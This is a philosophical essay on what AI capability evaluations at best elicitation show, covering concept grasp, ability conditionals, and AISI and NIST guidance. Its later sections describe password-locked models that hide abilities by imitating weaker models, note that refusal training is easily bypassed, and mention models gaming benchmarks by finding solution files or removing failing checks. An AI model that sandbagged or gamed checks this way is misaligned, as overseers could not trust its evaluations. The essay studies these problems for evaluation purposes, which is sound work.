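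Hunters, unlike archers in a competition, have to decide which shots to take. Sosa thinks the better kind of knowledge involves a similar skill of judging when one is likely enough to be right and holding back otherwise. A doctor who grasps informed consent will sometimes say that the notes don't settle the question. The consent test requires a label for every case, so the model can't show that it knows when to hold back.

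Sosa's account doesn't by itself separate mere from proper deployment. He defines a competence as a disposition to succeed with a certain aim, and a system might have such a disposition for reasons unrelated to understanding. Its successes would then manifest a competence but not a grasp of any concept.

### Reliable success without understanding

Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, give an example of reliable success without understanding. Irina, a figure skater, believes that a salchow is a jump that starts from the front outside edge of the skate and ends on the front inside edge. A skater actually takes off from the back inside edge and lands on the back outside edge of the other foot. Irina also has a neurological condition that makes her do a correct salchow, without noticing, whenever she tries to do one her way. She is reliably able to do the jump, but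 Bengson and Moffett deny that she knows how to do it.

In another version, Irina's coach has told her the correct edges and she believes him, but she has mixed up which edge is which. She has a true belief about how to do a salchow and can do one, but it still seems wrong to say that she knows how. If she taught the jump to someone else, she would keep making mistakes. Bengson and Moffett conclude that she lacks a good enough grasp of the concepts in her belief.

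Bengson and Moffett place what they call reasonable mastery between merely possessing a concept and mastering it fully. A child who has memorised that one and one make two possesses the concept of addition, in their view, but can't add. Someone with reasonable mastery can, roughly, apply the concept correctly in core cases under normal cognitive conditions. Bengson and Moffett have no general theory of which cases are core, but they think the person in Burge's example who doesn't know whether a contract has to be in writing can still have reasonable mastery of the concept, while someone who doesn't know whether contracts create obligations lacks it.

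Under this standard, the model's four errors are as informative as its 96 correct answers. If all four were about unconscious patients, the model would have failed on cases that are surely core. If they were about teenagers who understand an operation but are too young to legally consent, they would count for much less, even though the score would be the same.

Bengson and Moffett also discuss a person who tries to add but always gives the answer to the corresponding subtraction, saying, for example, that seven and five make two. They think whether she can add depends on where the mistake happens. If she sometimes works out the sum correctly and something goes wrong between that step and her answer, she can add. If she never works it out, she understands addition poorly, even if the cause is neurological. A model that scores 55% with a plain prompt raises the same question. When it answers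 wrongly, it may have reached the right verdict but failed to report it, or it may never have reached it.

The salchow example is harder to apply to models. A model might label every case correctly but write, when asked, that consent requires only a signature. This mismatch resembles the one between what Irina does and what she believes, except that Irina's belief guides her attempts at the jump, while the model's written statement may not guide how it labels cases. The mismatch would show that at least one of the model's two performances doesn't come from a grasp of consent, but not which one.

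### Answers that someone else worked out

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that can hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour. Programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. The list would be enormous but finite, because a typist can produce only a limited number of different strings of letters in that time. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

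Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every clever thing it says. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so he appears to be playing brilliantly even though the grandmasters came up with all the moves.

Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour, such as reading it off a list, rule out intelligence. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films that we enjoyed, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds work differently from ours. He also thinks that a machine whose makers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, rather than its designers'. He admits that he can't say much about what his list-reading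 machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" in how it processes information.

A machine of this type for the consent test would store a label, chosen by a panel of ethicists, for every case description of up to a hundred words. It would match the panel on every such description, and all of its correct answers would be mere deployment. Nobody could build it, though, because the table would be too large. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of a hundred words. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, the table would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

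So evaluators needn't worry that a language model is a complete table of this sort, but it may contain part of one. A model that memorised the answers to some test items during training is in Jones's position for those items. If nobody has ever labelled anything like a given case, the model has no stored answer to copy. A run of correct labels on such cases must have some other explanation, although that explanation could still be a shortcut.

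### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP searches a table of past observations. EQUATION uses a formula from Newtonian physics:

*d* = ½ × *g* × *t*²

Here *d* is the distance, *t* is the time, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, which slows real objects down, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP at the times in the table. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%.

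Two imaginary scientists agree about all of this but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP, because she thinks understanding consists at least partly in doing well on the test. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION, because it internally represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP only has a list of times and distances. He regards the scores as indirect evidence about what is inside a system. Chen and colleagues call his view model-based, because it makes understanding depend on a system's internal representations and procedures, and hers ability-based, because it makes understanding depend on what the system can do.

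But someone with an ability-based view doesn't have to prefer LOOK-UP. Suppose the table contains only whole numbers of seconds, and a tester asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, which will be nearly right for a heavy object, and LOOK-UP has no answer. If the ability that matters is predicting falls of any duration, then EQUATION has it and LOOK-UP doesn't, despite their scores on the original test. Dr Benchmark's ranking depends on treating the original test as the measure of the ability.

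Model-based views also have a problem, because a system could have the right internal structure without that structure affecting its answers. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. So a model-based view must also require that the structure produce the system's answers. Proper deployment likewise requires that the system's answers come from its grasp of the concept.

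LOOK-UP's answers are correct because somebody measured the falls, not by accident. They are still mere deployment of any concept of how distance depends on time, because they come from the observers' work rather than from a grasp of that dependence. Luck is therefore only one source of mere deployment. Chen and colleagues allow that LOOK-UP might understand something narrower if its entries come from real measurements, but they think saying it understands gravity would be too generous.

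The two kinds of system can be hard to tell apart. Suppose that LOOK-UP also averages the two nearest entries when a time is missing. Without air resistance, the entries for 2 and 3 seconds would be 19.6 and 44.1 metres, so its answer for 2.5 seconds would be 31.9 metres, about 4% too high. With an entry for every tenth of a second, the error halfway between two entries would be about a centimetre. Few tests would then distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION unless they included times far beyond the end of the table. A language model that has read a great deal about medical consent might be similar. It could do very well on cases close to what it has read, and only cases far from that material would show whether it had more than the equivalent of a good look-up table.

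### Is grasp anything more than reliable use?

In all these examples except the complete tables, a different question would expose the problem. The child can't add two and three, and LOOK-UP gives no answer for 2.5 seconds. Kevin, the man who seemed to know about Ming vases, will accept a well-kept forgery. Irina will teach her pupils the wrong jump. One might conclude that grasping a concept is just using it correctly and reliably across a wide enough range of cases, and that mere deployment is correct use over a narrower range.

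Many philosophers have held some version of the view that possessing a concept means being able to use it appropriately. Chen and colleagues trace it to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, from which others concluded that someone understands the word "bottle" when they can use it appropriately in different contexts. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who would credit a robot with implicit knowledge of a language if it behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, however different its internal mechanisms were. Fodor calls a closely related view "pragmatist" and rejects it. Even Bealer, who is not a behaviourist, analyses concept possession as a reliable pattern in a thinker's intuitions. The view also fits how people judge one another, since examiners assess students' understanding without observing their internal mechanisms.

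If Block's machine is as unintelligent as he says, it is a counterexample to the view that grasping a concept consists in having the whole pattern of use, because it has that pattern and grasps nothing. Defenders of the view can object that the machine is physically impossible and that our reactions to impossible machines are weak evidence. That is a fair point about evidence, and the machine's impossibility is why evaluators don't need to test for a complete lookup table. But a claim about what grasp consists in should hold for imaginary cases too.

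Grasp of a concept may also fail to explain a model's performance. Gilbert Ryle held that a glass's brittleness is only the fact that it breaks easily, not the cause of its breaking. If grasp is similar, saying that a model sorted the cases correctly because it grasps consent means only that it is the sort of system that sorts them correctly. That gives a hospital little reason to trust it with an unusual case. Chen and colleagues note that one reason to look inside a system is to find a basis for expecting more of it than anyone has observed.

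Defenders can answer that a good record is itself a reason for trust. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, which was sensible for patients like those they had already treated. It is harder to say how far such a record supports trusting a drug with new kinds of patient, or a model with new kinds of case.

The dispute makes little difference to the invented test. Someone who thinks that grasp consists in a wide pattern of use would ask for many more cases, of many more kinds, than a hundred hospital cases under one prompt. Someone who thinks that grasp lies behind the pattern would want the same additional cases as evidence. To choose them, both would have to decide which differences between cases should change the verdict, and Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that this brings the two kinds of account together in practice. The two sides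 would still disagree about a model that passed every test anyone could devise, because only the first would consider the matter settled without knowing how the model did it.

### Being able to learn a concept and being able to use it

A test given to a person usually measures that person's grasp of a concept. With elicitation, it is less clear whose grasp is being measured, because evaluators may change the system in order to test it. *Conceptualism and Concept Acquisition*, a paper about how people get their most basic concepts from experience, draws a helpful distinction between the capacity to deploy a concept and the immediate ability to deploy it. Socrates had never heard of nuclear bombs and couldn't think about them. But unlike a largemouth bass, he had the capacity to deploy the concept, because he was the kind of thing that could do so after suitable experience and development.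 Most adults today have the immediate ability, because the concept is ready for use in their thoughts, even if they aren't sure whether an atomic bomb is the same thing.

The other example is Mary, a scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who lives in a black-and-white room and has never seen anything red. She can't yet think of red the way people who have seen it do. She has only the capacity to think of it that way, and gains the immediate ability when she leaves the room and sees something red.

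According to *Conceptualism and Concept Acquisition*, the capacity to have a concept isn't even partial possession of it. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that if this capacity were enough, everyone would be born with every concept they could ever learn. The same argument applies to neural networks. An untrained network has random weights and produces gibberish, but the right training could turn it into a model that sorts consent cases well. If the capacity counted as possession, the untrained network would already have the concept of consent and every other concept it could be trained to use.

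A score of 96% at best elicitation therefore supports at least the capacity, which is a very weak conclusion. Whether it also supports an immediate ability depends on how the evaluators got the score. If they left the weights alone and only told the model to put its answer on the last line, whatever it used to sort the cases was already in place before the test. If they trained it on thousands of labelled consent cases, the trained model may have the immediate ability, while the original may have had only the capacity, like Mary in her room. Even an immediate ability is not enough for proper deployment, since people who can readily think about nuclear bombs may be quite confused about them.

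A prompt that defines informed consent is an intermediate case. Someone could have explained nuclear bombs to Socrates over dinner, and he would have been able to think about them from then on. A model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations would need the explanation again every time. *Conceptualism and Concept Acquisition* suggests that people first deploy basic concepts by reflex, which acts like training wheels, and that their minds then retain the ability to deploy them unaided. A prompt can similarly support a model's use of a concept, but the weights don't change, so the model never becomes able to use the concept without the prompt.

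Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, recommends that any claim about a capacity specify which system has it, when, for what family of tasks, and with what inputs and resources. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes. They give identical answers to every question about the map. Both then receive reports that cover all fifteen possible connections between the six places in a different environment. One system makes a new map from the reports, and the other keeps using the old one. No further questions about the old map would have revealed this difference.

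Wu makes the same point about categories. A system might apply the rule "has a trigger and a charge" correctly to every possible device, yet be unable to work out a different rule from labelled examples. Adopting a stated rule also differs from finding that rule in examples. If the evaluators' prompt contained a definition of informed consent, the 96% is evidence that the model can apply a definition it has just received, but not that it could have worked out the definition itself or that it already had the concept.

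## What does a result at best elicitation show that a model can do?

When a model scores 96% at best elicitation, evaluators usually report that it *can* do the task. This is a weaker claim than saying it has the concept of informed consent, but it still depends on what "can" means. A score may not reflect ability, since a model that scored 55% might be able to do much better, and one that got every answer right might have been copying.

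A model that does a task reliably under some conditions may still be unable to do the task, because the conditions can include the answer. The conditions are the prompt, the sampling settings and any software around the model. Harding and Sharadin believe that most people who build and test models have something like reliable success under some conditions in mind when they say a model can do a task. This standard explains why the 55% score doesn't refute the claim, since another prompt works. But suppose an evaluator adds each pair of numbers herself and puts the total in the prompt, with an instruction to repeat it. The model will reliably output the right sum, so by this standard any model that can copy a number can add.

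### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional, a statement of the form "if this, then that". On the simplest version, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in 1910, a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to models. Once the evaluators have decided how to test a task, the definition is as follows:

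A model *M* is able to do the task if and only if there is some set of background conditions *B* in which, reliably across the test's queries, *M* succeeds at the task if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing the task.

Harding and Sharadin call the "if" part "trying", though they don't assume a model wants or intends anything. An output counts as an attempt at addition if "it is adding" predicts what the model would do in other circumstances better than rival explanations, such as "it is repeating a number from the prompt".

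They propose a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. A model following an instruction to always output 57 will fail the first check. A model following an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 may also answer 57, but its answer is likely to change when the tester only rewords the question.

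The definition requires reliability because one success proves very little. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random, whatever the prompt. It has some chance of answering any given question correctly, but nobody would say that it can answer them all. Harding and Sharadin don't set a threshold for reliability because how much it matters depends on the task. Evaluators may worry about even a single case of hate speech, for example.

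The definition also changes how to interpret the 55% score. Suppose that with the plain prompt the model answered "informed consent" 95 times, for all fifty valid cases and 45 of the fifty invalid ones. If an evaluator added to a valid case that the patient was heavily sedated, the model would probably still answer "informed consent", which would suggest that it isn't sorting by consent at all. Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, the evaluator discards outputs that fail the test for trying and checks how often the remaining ones are right. This would remove most of the answers behind the 55% score, so the score would be little evidence either way about what the model can do.

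Used carelessly, this procedure could make any model look good. A model that never tries has no failed attempts, and a model that tries only five times and happens to be right each time has a perfect record. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. They also want evaluators to fix the test for trying in advance, because anyone who chose it afterwards could dismiss every wrong answer as a failure to try. A wrong answer can be a genuine attempt. For example, a model that adds but doesn't carry will say that 28 + 34 is 52, and its answers will still respond to the right changes.

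### Abilities that the conditions hide or create

Many commercial chatbots have a content filter, which is separate software that blocks unwanted replies. Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect filter, one that stops every reply containing hate speech. The chatbot as a whole can't produce hate speech, but the model inside it still can, because it would succeed if it tried without the filter. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap. You can break the vase in one sense, but in another sense you can't until someone unwraps it. Philosophers say the wrapping masks the ability.

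Training can have a similar effect. Developers often fine-tune models on people's preferences so that the models refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly affects how often a model tries to fulfill such requests, because the training changes the weights relatively little, and clever prompts or further training can easily get around it.

They admit that a perfect version of this training would be a problem for their account. If no prompt could get the model to try, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One solution, borrowed from work on human abilities, is to require that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, this means having a reasonable chance of producing text that carries out the action. This requirement seems right for evaluators, who have little use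 for an ability that nothing could bring out.

Test conditions can also create the appearance of an ability, as when the evaluator writes each sum into the prompt. Harding and Sharadin say that their conditional excludes such cases, because a model that is repeating a number isn't trying to add. But whether the behavioural test reveals this depends on what the evaluator changes. If she replaces 23 with 24 but leaves the old total in the prompt, the model will still output 57, and she will see that it is copying. If she also changes the total to 58, the model will output 58, just as it would if it were adding.

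She therefore has to alter the prompt after the procedure has written it. The consent test needs the same precaution. Suppose a program summarises each case before the model sees it. If the program writes "the patient agreed without hearing the risks", it has already done most of the sorting, and the evaluators won't notice if they only give new cases to the program.

A fixed checklist is different because it is the same for every case, and the model still has to apply it to the facts. A model that applies it well will pass the test for trying and count as able to sort the cases under that prompt, even if the checklist supplied the concept.

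An ability in this sense can also rest on a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin point out that people often want to know what a model can do where they will use it, and for that purpose only changes that could occur there matter. In a hospital where every valid consent comes with a signed form and no invalid one does, a model that looks for signatures can sort that hospital's cases. Similarly, Kevin could earn an honest living with an auctioneer who handles only vases he has seen before. Harding and Sharadin even say that if some rule of thumb gave the right answer for every vase, it would be fair to say that Kevin could detect forgeries with it.

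They also accept that a behavioural test can't separate two capabilities that never differ in behaviour. Their example is "genuine" understanding of meaning and sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. Telling these apart might require looking inside the model. On their account, then, a capability claim means that the model reliably gets a kind of task right in some conditions, when it is doing that task and not another, however it does so.

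### What evaluators change to raise a score

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists five kinds of elicitation method: better prompts, external tools, choosing among several answers, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise one another. It cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computing power would. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model.

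Changing the prompt is the elicitation method that takes the fewest resources. Evaluators may remove an ambiguity, change the layout, or ask the model to plan or to divide the task into steps. They can do this by hand or have another language model propose and test revisions. With reasoning models, they can also raise the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that more effort generally improves performance but costs more, and that the trade-off depends on the subject.

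Evaluators can also put worked examples in the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting. For the consent test, these might be five cases with their correct labels. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help mainly by getting the model to try the intended task, whereas asking a model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying. This distinction is useful, but a single prompt can have both effects. Five labelled cases show the model what the task is, and they may also show it where the line between valid and invalid consent falls.

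Tools let the model do things it can't do by producing text alone. AISI mentions a command line, a Python interpreter, and internet access. A model that is poor at long multiplication can write a short program and report the result. Whether this shows that the model can multiply depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that turns a sequence of tokens into scores for the next token, and treat everything else as background conditions. On that view, the evaluators have found conditions in which the model gets multiplications right, although the interpreter did the arithmetic. For most practical purposes, it is clearer to say that the model can multiply *with a Python interpreter*.

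Another method is to generate several answers and choose one. Suppose a model gets a consent case right 80% of the time, and its errors on separate attempts are independent. If evaluators ask it five times and take the majority answer, they will be right about 94% of the time. The gain disappears if the model makes the same mistake on every attempt. Evaluators can also count the case as a success if any of the five answers is right, but then they are choosing with an answer key, which a doctor with a real patient doesn't have. Lacking an answer key matters less for tasks such as programming, where a user can often run each program and keep one that works.

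A scaffold organises many calls to the model. It might have the model draft an answer, look for errors and revise, or have several copies of the model debate before one of them writes the verdict. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a sufficiently complex scaffold as part of a new model, because it contributes so much to the result. Their general rule is that whatever stays the same across all the evaluations can count as part of the model.

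Fine-tuning changes the weights, so on Harding and Sharadin's view it also produces a new model. Results from the new model can still be indirect evidence about the old one. If the original model took months to train and an hour of fine-tuning makes it sort consent cases well, it probably already had most of what it needed. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing power required might measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

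### How evaluators run an elicitation experiment

AISI uses a checklist to make elicitation experiments easier to repeat and compare. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study, which is a small trial. In the consent example, the baseline is the 55% score with the plain prompt, which researchers need to measure how much the better prompt helped. A pilot might reveal that the marking program rejects answers with a full stop at the end, or that the model refuses any case that mentions surgery. AISI also tells researchers to find and fix the worst failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and report methods that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them.

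The checklist also covers data leakage, which happens when information from the final test gets into the development of the prompt or model. Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay study showed how much this can inflate a score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand
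- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30% of the items, for the final reported result

These percentages are a rule of thumb, and the Network says the absolute number of items usually matters more. Dividing a small test makes the final result much less precise. If the evaluators in the consent example had only a hundred cases, they might keep 25 for the final result. A model that got 24 of them right would score 96%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to nearly 100%. The same score on a hundred fresh cases would give an interval from about 90% to 99%.

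Official guidance of this kind is new. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and asks for comments by the end of March. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the International Network completed its first best-practice document in July. The Network's document builds on the NIST draft and gives outside testers more specific advice about elicitation.

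The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators comparing models should always mark the models' answers in the same way, but needn't always use the same prompts. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, each may need a prompt that suits it. Harding and Sharadin reach the same conclusion from their definition, which allows the background conditions to vary.

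The Network also wants evaluators to record which company ran the model and whether its safeguards were on. The same underlying model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, for example because one stores the weights less precisely to save money. A claim about what "the model" can do at best elicitation may therefore be true of only some providers' versions.

### Why safety evaluators look for the highest score

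Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities worry most about scores that are too low. If they report that a model can't help someone break into a computer network, and a user then finds a prompt that makes it do so, the report gave false reassurance, which is worse than no report. AISI lists avoiding underestimates as a key priority in its work on cyberattacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* likewise defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform a task, and similar tasks, in a deployment.

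The best score that evaluators find isn't automatically an upper bound on anything. Write *E* for the methods they tried and *U* for the methods that users will try. Leaving aside chance variation, two things are true:

- the best score in *E* can't be higher than the best score that any possible method would give
- the best score in *E* is an upper bound for users only if no method in *U* does better

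The first follows from what "best" means, so the evaluators' result is a *lower* bound on what is possible. The second depends on how evaluators compare with users. AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. A government team that spent a month on elicitation can reasonably claim to have done at least as well as an amateur who spends a weekend on it. It can't so easily claim this about another government, or about everyone who will use the model after better methods become public.

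Safety evaluators often care more about what people can do with a model than about what the model can do alone. Harding and Sharadin treat claims about the two as separate. For instance, inexperienced programmers might be able to write malicious software with a model's help even if the model couldn't write it without them. How much of the work the model did may not matter much to someone deciding whether to release it.

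Elicitation doesn't always aim for a model's best performance. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators should elicit capabilities to whatever level suits what they want to measure. A hospital that wants to know how a chatbot will perform in everyday use should test it with the kind of prompts its doctors write. Testing with a prompt that an expert spent a week refining would produce too high an estimate, unless the hospital planned to use that prompt itself.

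### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Evaluators normally can't check whether elicitation has worked. If they try everything they can think of and a model still scores 60%, either 60% is the best it can do or they have missed something. Researchers have got around this by hiding an ability in a model and testing whether elicitation methods can recover it. They know how well the model performs when the ability isn't hidden, so they can tell whether a method has recovered it completely.

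In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models trained to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to fully restore the good performance without the password. Fine-tuning on one ability also restored others, including some locked with different passwords. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less reliable when good demonstrations are unavailable, as might happen if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating.

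Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tested a wider range of methods on password-locked models and on a new kind of model whose hidden abilities are harder to bring out. They compared fine-tuning with prompting techniques, such as giving worked examples, and with activation steering, which directly alters the network's internal activity while it is running. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction and write computer programs.

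| Method | Multiple-choice questions | Programming, with the harder-to-unlock models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model | Failed |
| Activation steering | Failed | Failed |
| Fine-tuning | Effective | Recovered the hidden ability |

Combining techniques also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that evaluators should fine-tune the model if they can. An evaluator who used only prompts would have found the hidden knowledge in the multiple-choice test but missed the hidden programming ability.

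The programming task was probably harder to unlock because its answers are longer. A multiple-choice question needs only one correct letter, so a prompt has to overcome whatever is suppressing the model's ability for just one token. A program may need hundreds of correct tokens in a row, and the model can slip back into poor performance at any of them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every token the model produces.

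These experiments are good evidence that elicitation can recover an ability a model already has. They don't establish that the model already had every ability it shows after elicitation, because a method such as fine-tuning on thousands of consent cases might create an ability instead of unlocking one. Evaluators could check by giving the same training to a comparison model that they have good reason to think never had the ability. If the comparison model improves just as much, the training probably taught the ability to both models.

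Greenblatt and colleagues' result about different passwords is more convincing on this point than the recoveries themselves. Demonstrations of one skill are unlikely to have taught the model an unrelated one, so if the unrelated skill also returns, the training must have removed something that was suppressing both. Similarly, training Hofstätter and colleagues' models only to stop refusing, which doesn't require good demonstrations of the task, also restored their hidden programming ability.

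Even in these cases, the researchers hid and then recovered only a level of performance. A locked model that answers chemistry questions when given the password might understand chemistry, or it might remember many sentences about it. A method that recovered the model's full score would do so in either case.

### A high score by any available route

Evaluators who want to avoid underestimating a model have no reason to reject a prompt for being too helpful. They are trying to find out what results a user could get, and if a user could write the same prompt, the user could get the same result. Searching for the best prompt also favours helpful ones. Suppose the evaluators in the consent example try two hundred prompts. Half only clarify the task, and the other half divide informed consent into a series of easier questions. If dividing the concept up raises scores, the highest-scoring prompt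 will be one that does so. Someone who wanted to know whether the model grasps consent would be more interested in the best score from the prompts that only clarify the task, even though it is lower.

Safety evaluators object to some ways of getting a high score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may search for a benchmark's answers online, find a solution file left in the test environment, or remove the checks that their code fails. Such a success gives no evidence of how the model would do on a problem that nobody has solved for it. The network recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and reading the records of what the model did.

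A model can apply a method to new targets without grasping the relevant concept. A model that has memorised a thousand effective scam letters and can change the names may be about as useful to a fraudster as one that understands trust. An evaluator estimating the risk of fraud can reasonably give both models the same score, but that score doesn't show whether either model has the concept of trust.

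Evaluators often have information that would help answer that question, though they may not publish it. The Network advises them to record every setting they tried, including the ones they discarded, and how each change affected the results. Suppose that 150 of the 200 consent prompts gave scores above 90%, including several that barely described the task. Then the model evidently needed very little help. If only the prompts with a checklist gave scores that high, a reader who saw the full record would have good reason to ask how much the high scores depended on the checklist.

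## When does the help given to a model supply the concept?

Help can raise a score without containing anything about the task, unlike a checklist for consent, which tells a model something about consent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small computer games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying things. It did so on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models; on the standard setup it scored 70.3%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on an adapted setup and 49.8% on the standard one.

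An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% and 62.7% in September. The Next Web's headline was *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a harness is the software around a model.) Whether the headline is right depends on what the adapted setup did.

### What the adapted setup changed

A game takes many moves, during which the software sends the model a series of requests. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. These general descriptions come from the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and apply whichever company made the model.

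OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happens without this memory. In July, the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

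ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one, which let the model keep its earlier work. Extra reasoning made little difference on the adapted setup, which suggests that much of the effort on the standard setup went into recovering lost work. The model scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", so better handling of long conversations may account for a good deal of the gain.

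Wu says outside help can supply a finished representation, preserve one that the model has produced, or carry out part of the inference needed to produce one. We can tell which of these happened from the descriptions of the adapted setup, but not from a gap between two scores. When a game begins, there is no reasoning about it to preserve, so whatever the software later carries from move to move comes from the model's own play. Suppose a detective forgets each interview as soon as it ends and has only a few lines in a notebook to remind her. If her assistant starts keeping full records of her thinking, she will solve more cases, but nobody would say that the assistant solved them.

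The headline is right that the software explains the difference between the two scores, but this doesn't show that the software worked out the rules of the games. The lower score is also informative because it partly reflects how well a model decides what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup. According to The Decoder, it told critics in July that it excludes company-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

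In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness for the same games that supplies more than memory. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, although some of the gain came from replaying games with scores below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better result. Schema contains a method for finding rules, but not the rules of any game. The result is therefore better evidence that the model can grasp a game's rules than that it would have known how to investigate them without Schema.

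The agents in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, similarly combine memory with method. They try short series of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The files store what an agent has worked out, while the routine of testing and recording comes from the system's design.

### Four prompts for the consent test

A rough test of whether help supplies a concept is whether someone who lacked the concept could have written the help. The engineers who built the adapted setup didn't need to know the rules of any of the games, but whoever wrote the consent checklist had to know a good deal about consent.

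Suppose evaluators try four new prompts on the consent test, and each raises the score from 55% to 96%. The first only clarifies the task, by naming the medical standard and specifying where to put the answer. It contains nothing about which agreements are valid, so its result is the best evidence of the four for what the model had before the prompt, although that could still be a shortcut rather than the concept.

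The second prompt tells the model to reason in steps before answering but doesn't list the steps. If the model then writes that the patient was sedated, that sedation can prevent someone from weighing risks, and that the agreement is therefore invalid, it has supplied these considerations itself. The prompt gave it room to work, as paper does for someone doing long division. Success shows that the model already had these considerations but couldn't reliably combine them in an immediate answer. If the prompt lists the steps, however, the evaluator has decided what matters.

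The third prompt gives a full definition of informed consent. To apply it, the model needs some grasp of what it means to know a risk, to be able to decide, and to agree freely, but it need not have already combined these ideas into the concept of informed consent. Evaluators could check whether the definition alone is enough by replacing "informed consent" with an invented name, such as "tarvic agreement", and giving the prompt to a fresh copy of the model. If the score is still 96%, the definition is enough, and the model may not have used anything it already knew about informed consent.

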